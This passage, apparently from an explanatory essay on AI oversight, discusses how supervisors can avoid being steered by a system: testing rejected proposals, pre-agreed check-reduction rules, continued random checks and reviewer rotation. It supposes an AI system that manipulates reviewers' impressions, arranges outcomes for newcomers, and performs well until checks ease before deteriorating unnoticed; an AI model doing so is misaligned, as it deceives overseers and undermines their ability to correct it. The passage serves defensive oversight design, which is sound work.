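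Supervisors also need to see what would have happened with work they rejected. Otherwise they could miss a system's improvement because of the hot stove effect, in which people avoid an option after bad results and so stop learning about it. Denrell's work on this effect strongly supports testing a random sample of rejected proposals, in a safe copy of the environment where possible. But full feedback has limits, since the exponential weights algorithm was easy to steer even though it received both options' rewards.

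A written decision rule can limit the influence of early results if people agree on it before seeing them. For example, a team might reduce its checks only after 300 consecutive random checks without a serious fault. If the true fault rate were 1% or higher, a run that long would happen less than 5% of the time. The rule also doesn't depend on how the successes felt or which ones came first. The evidence for written rules is mixed, though. The experiments with false labels and tips showed that people can keep following a rule after it stops being true if nothing exposes the mistake. Some random checks therefore have to continue after the team reduces them, because a system could perform well for 300 checks and then deteriorate unnoticed.

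The case for rotating reviewers is weaker and more indirect. Rotation could help because a new reviewer doesn't share her predecessor's first impressions, and a system with a long record of one person's choices can predict that person better than it can predict a newcomer. But the people steered in the bandit task started with no experience of either option, so a newcomer may be the easiest person to influence. She should probably start with test cases and old work whose results are known, so that her first impressions come from outcomes the system didn't arrange.
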